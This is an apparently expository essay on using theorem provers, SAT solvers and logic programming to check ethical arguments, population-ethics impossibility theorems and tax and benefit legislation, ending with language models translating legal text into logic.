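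Removing names blocks the John Doe maxim, but a maxim can still be tailored through its purpose. The murder proof requires someone else to have a motive to murder Karli, so it would fail if her purpose gave nobody such a motive. Olson replies that she can never be certain that she has no rivals. He also accepts that a killer could truthfully describe a murder as "destroying a collection of cells", and that this description might pass the test. He writes that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

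### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect permits some actions that cause harm, provided that the harm is a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it in five clauses:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones.
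4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

They left the fifth clause out of the encoding, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

The deontic cognitive event calculus combines a first-order theory of how events change facts over time with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and conditional obligation. Rules of inference, rather than possible worlds, give each operator its meaning. Its prover, ShadowProver, replaces formulas containing these operators with plain symbols so that an ordinary first-order prover can run, and alternates this step with applying the operators' rules.

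The encoding needs a test for whether one effect is a means to another. To test whether a person's death is a means to saving others, the program removes every formula that mentions that person. If the others are then no longer saved, the death counts as a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent acts. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Switching would save the two even if that person weren't there, so the death is a side effect and the action is permissible. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Nothing else would stop it, so the death is a means and the action fails clause 4, the only clause on which the two cases differ. The results match the pattern Hauser and colleagues found when they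 put trolley problems to people in 2007.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the values behind these verdicts themselves, assigning −1 to each death and 0 to everything else. They set the threshold in clause 2 at 0.5 and entered a duty to save the two people, from which ShadowProver derived the agent's good intention. They say they would ideally derive the duty from more basic premises. The agent also passed the test for bad intentions, because nothing in the premises implied that it had any. Checking a real system would require access to its intentions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that they could not verify a complete black box.

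They call their definition of a means "far from perfect". Suppose the worker on the side track first gives the agent the key to the switch. Removing every formula about the worker also removes the key, so the agent can no longer save anyone. The program would then count the worker's death as a means, although the death did nothing to save the two people.

The printed formula for clause 1 also seems to have one "not" too many. It is satisfied when the premises fail to prove that refraining is *not* required, so an action that consistent premises explicitly forbid would pass. A prover cannot catch this kind of mistake, because the formula is well-formed.

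### Errors, premises and verdicts

Singh's inconsistency is the clearest error the tools caught, though it concerns maxims nobody would act on. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that provers also helped them find and fix minor issues in Gewirth's argument, chiefly missing premises. The tools missed the more serious errors because the proofs were valid and the axioms were consistent. Two further checks would have exposed them. One is to delete the premise that should matter most, such as "I act for a purpose", and see whether the conclusion still follows. The other is to look for a model of each theorem's assumptions, as well as of the axioms.

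Provers have been more useful for exposing premises. A reader of *Reason and Morality*, the 1978 book in which Gewirth presented his argument, might not notice where it moves from need to duty, but anyone encoding it in Isabelle has to write that step down. Olson's proofs likewise show that his case against murder depends on other people having a motive to kill the murderer, whereas many people would say that murder is wrong for a different reason.

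In other cases, people supplied the moral judgement. They gave the trolley program its duty to rescue and the value of each life as inputs. A later paper, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), reuses the doctrine of double effect and adds the premise that killing is wrong because it ends the victim's chance of reaching any future goal. The simulation depends on this substantive moral view but does not test it.

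*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) encodes T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is permissible if people can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The framework determines what is reasonable by comparing the reasons of the people affected. This requires a measure of how strong each person's reasons are, and choosing the measure is itself a moral judgement.

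## What do machine-checked impossibility theorems establish in ethics?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that several principles, each attractive on its own, cannot all be true. This means that no theory can satisfy all of them, including theories nobody has thought of yet, whereas the encodings of Gewirth and Kant each tested a single theory.

The shop's three conflicting rules about the shutter and the alarm had the same structure, and the contradiction did not show which one the manager should change. A proof that X, Y and Z are inconsistent also proves that any two of them rule out the third. A prover certifies all three of these arguments equally, so a person has to decide which one to accept.

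### The repugnant conclusion

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known problem is the repugnant conclusion, which comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows directly from total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. But people who reject total utilitarianism can also be led to the same conclusion in small steps.

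In this example, a life at welfare level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | People (billions) | Welfare of each person | Average | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | 20 | 100 for half, 40 for half | 70 | 1,400 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Z | 655,360 | about 1 | about 1 | about 657,000 |

Parent and Benzmüller encoded a short version of the argument, called the mere addition paradox. It has three premises:

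- **P0:** A is better than B.
- **P1:** A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living.
- **P2:** B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality.

If "better than" is transitive, P1 and P2 imply that B is better than A, which contradicts P0. Repeating the move from A to B doubles the population and cuts welfare by a quarter each time, so sixteen rounds lead from A to Z.

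Someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion needs only one of the sixteen rounds to fail, but P0 is the stronger claim that the first round fails. The argument for P0 is that the rounds are all alike, so someone who objects to the whole series has no obvious reason to accept the first.

Each way to avoid the contradiction has a drawback. Total utilitarians reject P0 and accept Z. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average welfare, reject P1 because the average falls from 100 to 70. But if ten people have welfare 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75. Average utilitarians must therefore prefer adding someone whose life is bad to adding ten people whose lives are good, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. The American philosopher Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity instead.

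### Where the proof uses transitivity

Parent and Benzmüller used Åqvist's system E, in which obligations depend on a ranking of possible worlds. They defined comparisons between populations in terms of permission. "A+ is at least as good as A" means that, given that one of the two exists, A+ is permitted. "A is better than B" means that, given A or B, A is permitted and B is forbidden. Transitivity is then an assumption about the ranking of worlds, and a user can replace it with something weaker:

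- **Acyclicity:** worlds never form a circle in which each is strictly better than the next.
- **Quasi-transitivity:** "strictly better" is transitive, but "equally good" need not be.
- **Interval order:** all worlds are comparable, and each can be pictured as a range on a scale. One world is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. This suits judgements that are too coarse to register small differences.

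The results depend partly on whether "best" means optimal (at least as good as every alternative) or maximal (not worse than any alternative).

| Assumption about the ranking | "Best" means optimal | "Best" means maximal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Contradiction in finite models |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction |
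| Transitivity | Contradiction | Contradiction in finite models |
| Transitivity, with all worlds comparable | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Acyclicity avoids the contradiction because it rules out only circles of strict betterness. If A and A+ are equally good, A can be better than B, and B better than A+, without forming such a circle. Someone choosing among all three can then choose A, since neither of the others is better. The drawback is that B is better than one of two equally good populations and worse than the other.

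Under the interval-order condition, if A's range lies above B's and B's lies above A+'s, then A's lies above A+'s, so A+ cannot be at least as good as A.

Parent and Benzmüller present weakening transitivity as a less extreme solution than abandoning it. This seems right for acyclicity, but the solution works only if A and A+ are tied. Many people think that extra good lives make an outcome better, not just no worse. If A+ is strictly better than A, and each population corresponds to one world, the three worlds form a cycle, which acyclicity forbids.

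Quasi-transitivity is less convincing as a solution, because it needs several worlds for the same population. If each population had only one world, A would be better than B and B better than A+, so A would be better than A+, contradicting P1. The premises are consistent in a four-world model with two B worlds, one of which cannot be compared with the A+ world. But Parfit's argument assumes that the outcomes differ only in their populations, so it is unclear how the two B worlds could differ.

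The entries about finite models come from an argument that the tools could only partly automate. Sledgehammer found the contradiction for models with up to seven worlds and timed out on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller then proved the general result by hand:

1. By P1, there is an A+ world that no A world or A+ world beats.
2. By P2, some world beats it when the choice is between A+ and B, so that world must be a B world.
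3. By P0, some A world or B world beats this B world. It cannot be an A world, because that world would also beat the A+ world in step 1.
4. So another B world beats it. The same reasoning applies to that B world, and so on without end.

The premises can therefore all be true only if there is an endless series of ever better B worlds. Parent and Benzmüller mention this option but call it questionable, because system E makes everything obligatory when there is no best world. They leave philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive.

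### Arrhenius's theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems that replace Parfit's particular populations with general conditions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the structure of such proofs as a cycle of outcomes in which the principles require each to be better than the next. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives much shorter versions of the proofs. His version of the second theorem takes three steps and starts with any number of people, say 100, at an excellent level of welfare.

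1. Raise them all to 101 and add a large number of people at level 1. The result is at least as good, because everyone already there is better off and the new lives are worth living.
2. Move everyone to level 2. The result is at least as good, provided that the added group was large enough. This step relies on a condition called inequality aversion, which says that, for any loss to the better-off, some number of gains to the worse-off makes up for it.
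3. Raise everyone to level 3. The result is better, because the population is the same size and everyone is better off.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, a large population at level 3 is better than the original one at level 100. Only the third step is claimed to be a strict improvement, so someone could again avoid the contradiction by requiring only acyclicity and treating the other steps as ties.

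Thomas also found a mistake in the sixth theorem, which Arrhenius favoured. The theorem compares two additions to an existing population. One adds people with excellent lives, and the other adds some people with terrible lives and a huge number with lives barely worth living. Arrhenius claimed to prove that there is a single existing population for which the second addition can always be made better than the first, however many terrible lives it includes and however bad they are. Thomas could prove only that for each number and severity of terrible lives there is some such population, which may differ from case to case. He does not think this weaker conclusion is much less repugnant.

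The difference is the order of "there is" and "for every", which is easy to miss in prose. A prover would not accept the proof of the stronger statement until someone repaired it. Two remarks in Thomas's own note make a similar but harmless slip by reversing which population is better according to the repugnant conclusion. The formal statements and proofs give the correct order.

Formalization would also require stating Arrhenius's technical assumption that a finite number of small steps leads from any welfare level to any other. *Impossible Ethics* (Moberger 2024) reports Erik Carlson's argument that the conditions in all six theorems are inconsistent only given this assumption, and that we should reject it. A proof checker would list the assumption among the premises, but would not help anyone decide whether it is true.

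### Which principle should go?

Moberger argues that principles proved to be jointly inconsistent need not be equally doubtful. If one is less convincing than the rest, the others can serve as premises in a valid argument against it. He suggests applying this to Arrhenius's third theorem, where the condition that rules out a version of the repugnant conclusion seems less convincing than the condition that rules out the sadistic conclusion. In 2021, 29 authors jointly declared that an adequate theory of population ethics need not avoid the repugnant conclusion.

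Arrhenius raises the more worrying possibility that if carefully considered moral beliefs can contradict each other, no moral belief is reliable. Moberger replies that in a lottery with a trillion tickets and exactly one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although these beliefs cannot all be true. The principles in Arrhenius's theorems are also meant to hold for every possible population, so one of them might fail only in strange cases and still be nearly true, as Newton's mechanics is.

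The comparison is a good one, and it also shows the limits of what the theorems establish. An inconsistency shows that at least one principle has an exception, but not how common or important the exceptions are, so a policy adviser comparing two realistic populations might never encounter one.

Avoiding the conclusions named in a theorem does not necessarily solve the problem either. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows that a ranking of populations can avoid both conclusions while keeping standard axioms, but describes this solution as superficial. It also discusses how to modify the ranking for readers who also want to avoid the reversed repugnant conclusion.

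### Arrow's theorem in provers

Machine checking of impossibility theorems is more developed in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The field's central result is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. Suppose that voters rank at least three options, and a rule turns every possible combination of their rankings into a group ranking. Suppose also that the group prefers x to y whenever every voter does, and that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that any such rule makes one voter a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

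According to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023), Julian Blau found minor mistakes in the early proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem, and Arrow adjusted the theorem's conditions. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes how Tobias Nipkow later checked two more recent proofs in Isabelle. One contained no errors, but one statement needed an extra 20-line proof. The other omitted material in two places, and Nipkow could not formalize it as published. His finished versions were 350 and 300 lines long. Freek Wiedijk checked a proof in another system, Mizar, and *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) extended work on voting to Lean.

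Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin instead began by proving that if Arrow's theorem holds for two voters and three options, it holds for any larger finite number of either. A computer then only has to check the small case. Without ties, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 36 combinations, and a rule can assign any of six group rankings to each. This gives about 10²⁸ rules, too many to check one at a time. Tang and Lin therefore wrote Arrow's conditions as constraints on true-or-false variables and used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies all the constraints. The solver found that none does, so no rule for two voters and three options meets Arrow's conditions.

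### Searching for new theorems

Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used this approach to look for theorems nobody had stated. Their subject was how to rank sets of possible outcomes when the probabilities are unknown. A voter might have to compare a tie between two candidates with a tie between three, for example. Two principles seem hard to reject:

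- **Dominance:** adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- **Independence:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse the order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that no ranking satisfies both principles when there are six or more outcomes. Geist and Endriss checked this by computer in three stages:

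1. **Reduce the problem to a fixed size.** They proved that if certain axioms are inconsistent for some number of outcomes, they are inconsistent for any larger number. Deleting outcomes from a larger ranking leaves a smaller one that still satisfies the axioms. This works only for axioms of a particular logical form, which Geist and Endriss define.
2. **Translate the axioms.** Six outcomes form 63 non-empty sets. The program uses one variable for each claim that one set is at least as good as another, and one for each such claim about single outcomes, which makes 4,005 variables. Each axiom becomes a finite list of constraints on them.
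3. **Run a SAT solver.** It found the constraints unsatisfiable in about five seconds. Checking every possible ranking of the 63 sets would have meant examining about 10⁹⁷ of them.

They then tested every combination of 20 axioms from the literature, for up to eight outcomes. This made about 8.4 million problems, which would have taken roughly 100 days at one second each. The search took about a day because many answers follow from others. Any set that contains an inconsistent set of axioms is also inconsistent, and any subset of a consistent set is also consistent.

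The search found 84 theorems. Each was minimal, meaning that the axioms become consistent if any one is removed or if there are fewer outcomes. The solver also produced proofs that a separate program could check, except for the five theorems that require eight outcomes.

One theorem overturned a published result. In 2000 Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had claimed that four axioms single out a particular ranking. Ritxar Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates one of them. Geist and Endriss's search showed that no transitive ranking satisfies all four when there are at least four outcomes. Their proof by hand is short. Let the outcomes, from best to worst, be a, b, c and d:

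1. One axiom expresses a dislike of uncertainty and makes {b} better than {a, c}. By independence, adding d gives that {b, d} is at least as good as {a, c, d}.
2. A weak form of dominance makes {c, d} better than {d}. By independence, adding a gives that {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}.
3. The last axiom says that improving the better of two outcomes improves the pair, so {a, d} is better than {b, d}.

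By transitivity, {b, d} is better than itself, which is impossible. The comparisons form a cycle, as in the mere addition paradox, although here only one of the three is strict.

The method does not carry over directly to Arrhenius's theorems. Inequality aversion requires that a large enough group exist, but a computer search limited to a thousand people may not include one. The axiom could then fail in the small case even though it holds when population size is unlimited, so a contradiction found in the small case would prove nothing about larger ones.

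### Can a program recognize an interesting theorem?

Geist and Endriss report that their 84 theorems differ greatly in interest. Some were already known, others were variants or direct consequences of known results, and some were new but used an odd combination of axioms. One theorem is that a ranking cannot both favour and disfavour uncertainty, which is obvious from the definitions.

Language models can also propose the principles themselves. In an informal trial, Claude wrote three impossibility proofs that were meant to be new:

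- **Moral uncertainty does not avoid Arrhenius's results.** The person running the trial found this somewhat interesting but obvious. A critic pointed out that one of the axioms played no part in the proof, and that another contained the words "for example", which have no place in a formal statement.
- **A theory that values both total welfare and the relief of the most serious complaints either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale.** The definition of relieving complaints did all the work, and the principle about welfare was irrelevant.
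- **An AI agent cannot satisfy five conditions for good behaviour.** This was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970, about the conflict between individual liberty and unanimous preferences.

Three sessions are too few to measure what language models can do. Finding principles that people would be surprised to have to give up is harder than the mathematics, since several of the best-known proofs in population ethics take only a few lines.

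A program could catch some of the faults in Claude's proofs. Deleting each premise in turn would reveal the unused axiom and the irrelevant principle about welfare. A prover with a library of known theorems could search for a derivation of the third result from Sen's. But the theorem about favouring and disfavouring uncertainty would pass both tests, because it needs both of its axioms and its proof doesn't require an earlier theorem. The length of a proof doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting either, since the theorem that corrected Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu has a three-step proof. That result was interesting because its axioms had seemed reasonable to experts, who had published the opposite. A program could estimate how reasonable an axiom seems by asking people or another model, but the score would be an opinion that a proof checker couldn't verify.

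## Can laws be encoded and checked for consistency?

Anyone who encodes an ethical theory has to decide what its axioms are, but a legislature has already written down the axioms of a statute. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) gives this as a reason why legislation is easier to encode than most expertise, which programmers first have to draw out of experts. Much legislation also consists of definitions, such as who counts as a British citizen. A program can apply these without an operator for obligation.

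### From a tax rule to a program

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code covers people who sell their home at a profit. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, use it to introduce Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law. In paraphrase, the section begins:

- **(a)** The profit is exempt from tax if, during the five years before the sale, the seller owned the home for at least two years and used it as their principal residence for at least two years.
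- **(b)(1)** The exemption cannot exceed $250,000.
- **(b)(2)(A)** For a married couple filing a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exemption in the past two years.

A simplified encoding contains a definition, a rule and an exception:

```
definition  qualifies := days_owned ≥ 730 and days_lived_in ≥ 730
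rule        limit     := $250,000
exception   limit     := $500,000, if joint_return and couple_qualifies
```

The name *couple_qualifies* stands for the three conditions in (b)(2)(A). A user can now enter the facts of a case to calculate the exemption. A single seller who owned the home for three years, lived there for 800 days and made $300,000 on the sale has an exemption of $250,000 and owes tax on the remaining $50,000. For a couple who meet the conditions, the limit is $500,000. If the programmer left out the word "exception", both limits would apply to that couple with no rule for choosing between them, and Catala would stop with an error.

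The statute leaves some details open. Two calendar years can contain 731 days, but a regulation counts each year as 365 days for this purpose, so the total is 730. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. Someone who lives in a rented flat for two years, then buys it and lets it to a tenant for two years before selling, would therefore qualify. Lawyers and programmers working together encoded about 15% of the section in four two-hour sessions.

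### The British Nationality Act

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic in two months, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues put the complete version at about 500 rules. They wrote the program in Prolog, a language based on rules of the form "A if B and C". To determine whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion and prompts the user for the facts it needs, such as where Peter was born.

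Prolog treats "not X" as "there is no proof of X". This works well for most exceptions, because a rule then applies unless the program can prove that an exception does. It fails for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled there, "unless the contrary is shown". A simple encoding goes wrong as follows:

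1. The baby's parents are unknown, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies.
2. It therefore treats "neither parent qualifies" as true.
3. This counts as showing the contrary, so the baby is not a citizen.

The Act is meant to have the opposite result. Sergot and colleagues avoided the problem by having the program ask the user, once both parents are known, whether the parents failed to qualify.

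Encoding this provision also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are found years later and neither qualifies, the reason for treating the child as a citizen disappears, but the Act has no rule for withdrawing the earlier conclusion.

### Four kinds of fault

Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use a made-up income tax to show how a law can conflict with itself. The normal rate is 20%. Households earning up to $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. With small changes, the same tax can illustrate three other faults:

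| Fault | What a tool looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A case covered by two rules, neither of which overrides the other | A household with $9,000 and three children |
| Gap | A case covered by no rule | A household with $30,000 and one child, if the drafter left out the normal rate |
| Circular definition | A chain of definitions that leads back to its start | The rate depends on income after tax, which depends on the rate |
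| Unreachable exception | An exception that a stronger rule overrides in every case | A 5% rate for incomes up to $5,000, if the 10% rule overrides it |

One example household is enough to prove that rules conflict or leave a gap. To show that an exception is unreachable, a solver has to prove that no household could benefit from it. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) applies a solver to a contract and finds planted errors of this kind, including claims that can never be paid. Circular definitions are the easiest to detect, and Catala rejects them before the program runs. Merigoux and colleagues had not come across one in real legislation.

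A plain consistency test can miss a conflict. The 10% and 15% rules are both true of a household with a low income and no children, so a solver will report that the rules are consistent. To find the conflict, the user has to ask whether any household falls under both. The test can also miss the conflict in Chisholm's rules, which contradict each other only once Jones stays at home.

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) uses a language model and a solver to analyse financial law, and it relies on the plain consistency test. If the solver finds a contradiction, the system revises its encoding until the contradiction is gone. This is reasonable when the model has encoded the statute incorrectly, but it would also hide a contradiction in the statute itself.

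### Errors in French benefits

Governments have practical reasons to want such checks. Goutagny and colleagues cite Phoenix, a Canadian payroll system that caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and cost the government an unplanned $2.2 billion.

Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Their results matched those of the government's online simulator in every case they could compare. They then read the simulator's source code and found that it omitted an exception that exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. The error was corrected after they reported it.

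Encoding the housing benefits law took longer. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, reports 106 pages of law, 7,000 lines of code, 50 hours of programming with a lawyer, and another 120 hours of legal research and other programming. The work exposed two mistakes in an executive order, which gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and left out a table of parameters. The government fixed both in July 2022.

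Goutagny and colleagues later checked the housing program with a solver. Their tool, CUTECat, works in a loop:

1. Run the program on one household and record which conditions were true.
2. Reverse one of those conditions and use the solver to find a household that fits the new combination.
3. Run the program on that household, and continue until there are no new combinations.

This produced 186,390 test households in less than seven hours. The tool can also choose round sums of money where possible, so that lawyers can check the results by hand. It found one conflict, between the rules for people who share a flat and the rules for people who rent a single room. Both apply to someone who shares a rented bedroom. Merigoux had already found the conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. They considered the case unlikely and never said which rule applies.

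Goutagny and colleagues also tested CUTECat on 20 copies of the program in which they had planted errors by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. It found all 20 errors, in about half a second on average, but these are the kinds of error it is designed to find. It could not have caught the €459 error, because a wrong amount need not contradict anything. In the French benefits, people found every genuine error first, by reading the law closely enough to program it.

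### Conflicts that the law resolves

Two rules that give different answers do not always make the law contradictory. Lawyers use three traditional maxims to decide which rule prevails:

- **The later rule** prevails over the earlier one.
- **The more specific rule** prevails over the more general one.
- **The higher rule** prevails over the lower one, as a constitution does over a statute.

Suppose a statute bans motor vehicles from public parks, and a later amendment allows gardeners to drive in to collect waste. On their wording alone, the two provisions contradict each other whenever a gardener drives in to collect waste. The amendment prevails because it is later and more specific.

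None of the maxims determines which rate applies to the household with $9,000 and three children. The same law introduced both reduced rates, and neither is more specific, since some poor households have few children and some large households are not poor. This is a real contradiction, which a legislature or court has to resolve.

A program can apply much of these maxims itself. Dates and ranks are simple data, and a prover can check whether one rule is more specific than another by testing whether its conditions imply the other's but not the reverse. Cases where the maxims conflict are harder, for example when an earlier rule is specific and a later one is general. Courts often keep the specific rule unless the legislature meant to replace it, and a program cannot determine that intent from the rules' dates.

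*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports an inconsistency in section 121 that a Prolog encoding detects but GPT-4o, an older model, missed even when it had the Prolog code. But the paper's prompts define an inconsistency as two rules that both apply to a situation and sometimes lead to different outcomes. By that definition, even the limits of $250,000 and $500,000 are inconsistent, although the statute expressly substitutes one for the other.

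In Catala, the programmer decides which rule is an exception to which, so a solver can find a missing priority but cannot tell when the programmer has put two rules in the wrong order. Merigoux and colleagues first let programs compare priorities while running, but dropped the feature because it was nearly impossible to explain and the statutes they studied did not need it.

### Rules about conduct

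Encoding traffic law takes more than calculating amounts, because drivers can break the law. Defeasible deontic logic can separate exceptions from breaches, as it did for the cottage fence. An ambulance driver who passes a red light on an emergency call falls under an exception and owes nothing, while any other driver who does so breaks the rule and owes a fine. A program that only calculates amounts could give both results, but it would not distinguish a fine from a fee for passing red lights.

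Several projects add this distinction to legal programming. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends Catala with operators for obligation and time. L4, a language Governatori and Wong presented in 2023, lets one legal rule defeat another. The DAPRECO project encoded the General Data Protection Regulation in a version of input/output logic. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds on that work, but warns that the approach will not scale if an expert has to hand-write a formula for every sentence.

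### Rules as code

Some governments have started to encode rules themselves. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), proposes that governments produce an official machine-readable version of their rules as part of rulemaking and publish it, an approach usually called "rules as code".

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office ran a two-year project on encoding legislation until the end of 2024. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) mentions two Dutch initiatives, RegelRecht and Regelspraak. *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy* (Rapson, McLaughlin et al., 2025) urged the G7 countries to adopt the approach. The Australian government's website service, GovCMS, has invited agencies to explore it in 2026 and advises them to start with a small piece of legislation.

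These projects are mainly meant to give people quick answers, and consistency checks are a possible by-product. According to GovCMS, the encoded rules in the Australian project exist alongside the legislation and do not replace it. If a court reads the statute differently from the programmer, the program is wrong even if it is consistent.

### Two coders, one text

Two people can encode the same statute differently because they read it differently. Guintchev (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, uses the EU's road transport regulation to show how vague or ambiguous wording leaves the coder to choose an interpretation. As a result, the law can be applied unevenly.

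Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Several articles of French benefits law compare a person's age with a limit, but someone born on 29 February has no birthday in most years, so programmers must decide whether that person reaches the age on 28 February or 1 March. The Catala programmers chose to round up to 1 March, according to *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024). *Rules, Computation and Politics* identifies three kinds of unnoticed choice in coding French housing benefits: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". Its researchers had no access to the government's code, so they wrote their own from the law and interviewed the officials who draft it.

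Each of the main projects produced only one encoding, so their work does not show how often independent coders would disagree. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) offers a way to find out by comparing several encodings of the same law and using their logical differences to generate cases where their results differ. Suppose one coder of section 121 required ownership and residence to overlap and another did not. The comparison could then generate the case of the seller who rented the flat before buying it, who would owe tax under only one of the encodings.

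A lawyer reviewing the code may not catch such choices. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students an encoding of part of section 121 in which they had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. Seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and only two of those seven spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging, given that the students had had a two-hour introduction to code and an unfamiliar tax law, but it is still a poor result for a mistake that could reverse who qualifies for the exemption.

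### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and no definition can settle every doubtful case in advance. Hart called this "open texture". Deciding whether something is a vehicle is hard for a program, but once someone has decided, applying the rule takes only one easy inference.

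The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. A working military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the ban was meant to exclude it. A program with a complete list of vehicles would still exclude the truck, perhaps wrongly.

One reply is to encode only laws that leave little room for interpretation. Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to areas such as taxes, benefits and pensions. This avoids most of the difficulty, but Section 121 still depends on which home is the seller's "principal residence", which is unclear for someone who spends half the year in each of two houses. The Catala program takes the dates of residence as input, so someone has to answer that question before running it.

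Sergot and colleagues' program can handle vague terms by giving conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes this as bracketing the vague concept until the user confirms that it applies. The program treats official discretion similarly. Where the Act lets the Secretary of State relax a time limit, the program has an extra rule that applies only if the Secretary of State decides it should.

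*Machina Pauliana* combines hand-written Catala code with a language model to apply a Dutch rule that can undo transactions made at creditors' expense before a bankruptcy. The model uses earlier court decisions to answer the questions on which the rule depends. The Catala code then applies the rule the same way every time, but the outcome is only as reliable as the model's answers.

How much legal work a program can do depends on the kind of case. In most benefit claims, people agree on the facts and categories, and the hard part is combining dozens of rules and exceptions correctly. A program can do nearly all of that. It can do almost nothing in a dispute about whether a bicycle is a vehicle, because people have to settle that question before the program runs.

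Courts often settle disputes by weighing values. In *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020) try to encode this weighing. They used Isabelle/HOL to formalize Lomfeld's theory of how judges balance values, along with the legal and everyday knowledge that the cases require, and applied it to disputes over who owns an animal.

The classic dispute of this kind is *Pierson v. Post*, decided in New York in 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. The majority ruled for Pierson, partly because a rule that hunters own only what they have caught is clear and prevents quarrels. The dissenting judge would have ruled for Post, because foxes were a pest and few people would hunt them if others could take the fox at the last moment.

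An encoding of this kind makes the disagreement explicit. Pierson wins if certainty outranks the encouragement of hunting, and Post wins if the ranking is reversed. A prover could verify that either judgment follows from its ranking, but the judges disagreed about the ranking itself.

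## Can language models translate moral and legal text into logic faithfully?

People took a long time to write the legal encodings described so far. A language model can draft an encoding directly from the text, a process researchers call autoformalization. But a prover checks only the formula it receives, so if the model mistranslates the text, the prover will give correct answers about the wrong rule.

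### One sentence, three formulas

Take the sentence "A doctor must keep a patient's secret unless a life is at risk." Let k stand for "the doctor keeps the secret" and r for "a life is at risk". The table shows three plausible translations in SDL and what follows from each.

| Formula | If no life is at risk | If a life is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| ¬r → O k | The doctor must keep the secret | Nothing follows |
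| (¬r → O k) and (r → P¬k) | The doctor must keep the secret | The doctor may tell |
| O(¬r → k) | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

O(¬r → k) means only that, in every acceptable world, the doctor keeps the secret or a life is at risk. So a duty to keep the secret does not follow, even when no life is at risk in the actual world. The same question of where to put the "ought" arises in Chisholm's sentences.

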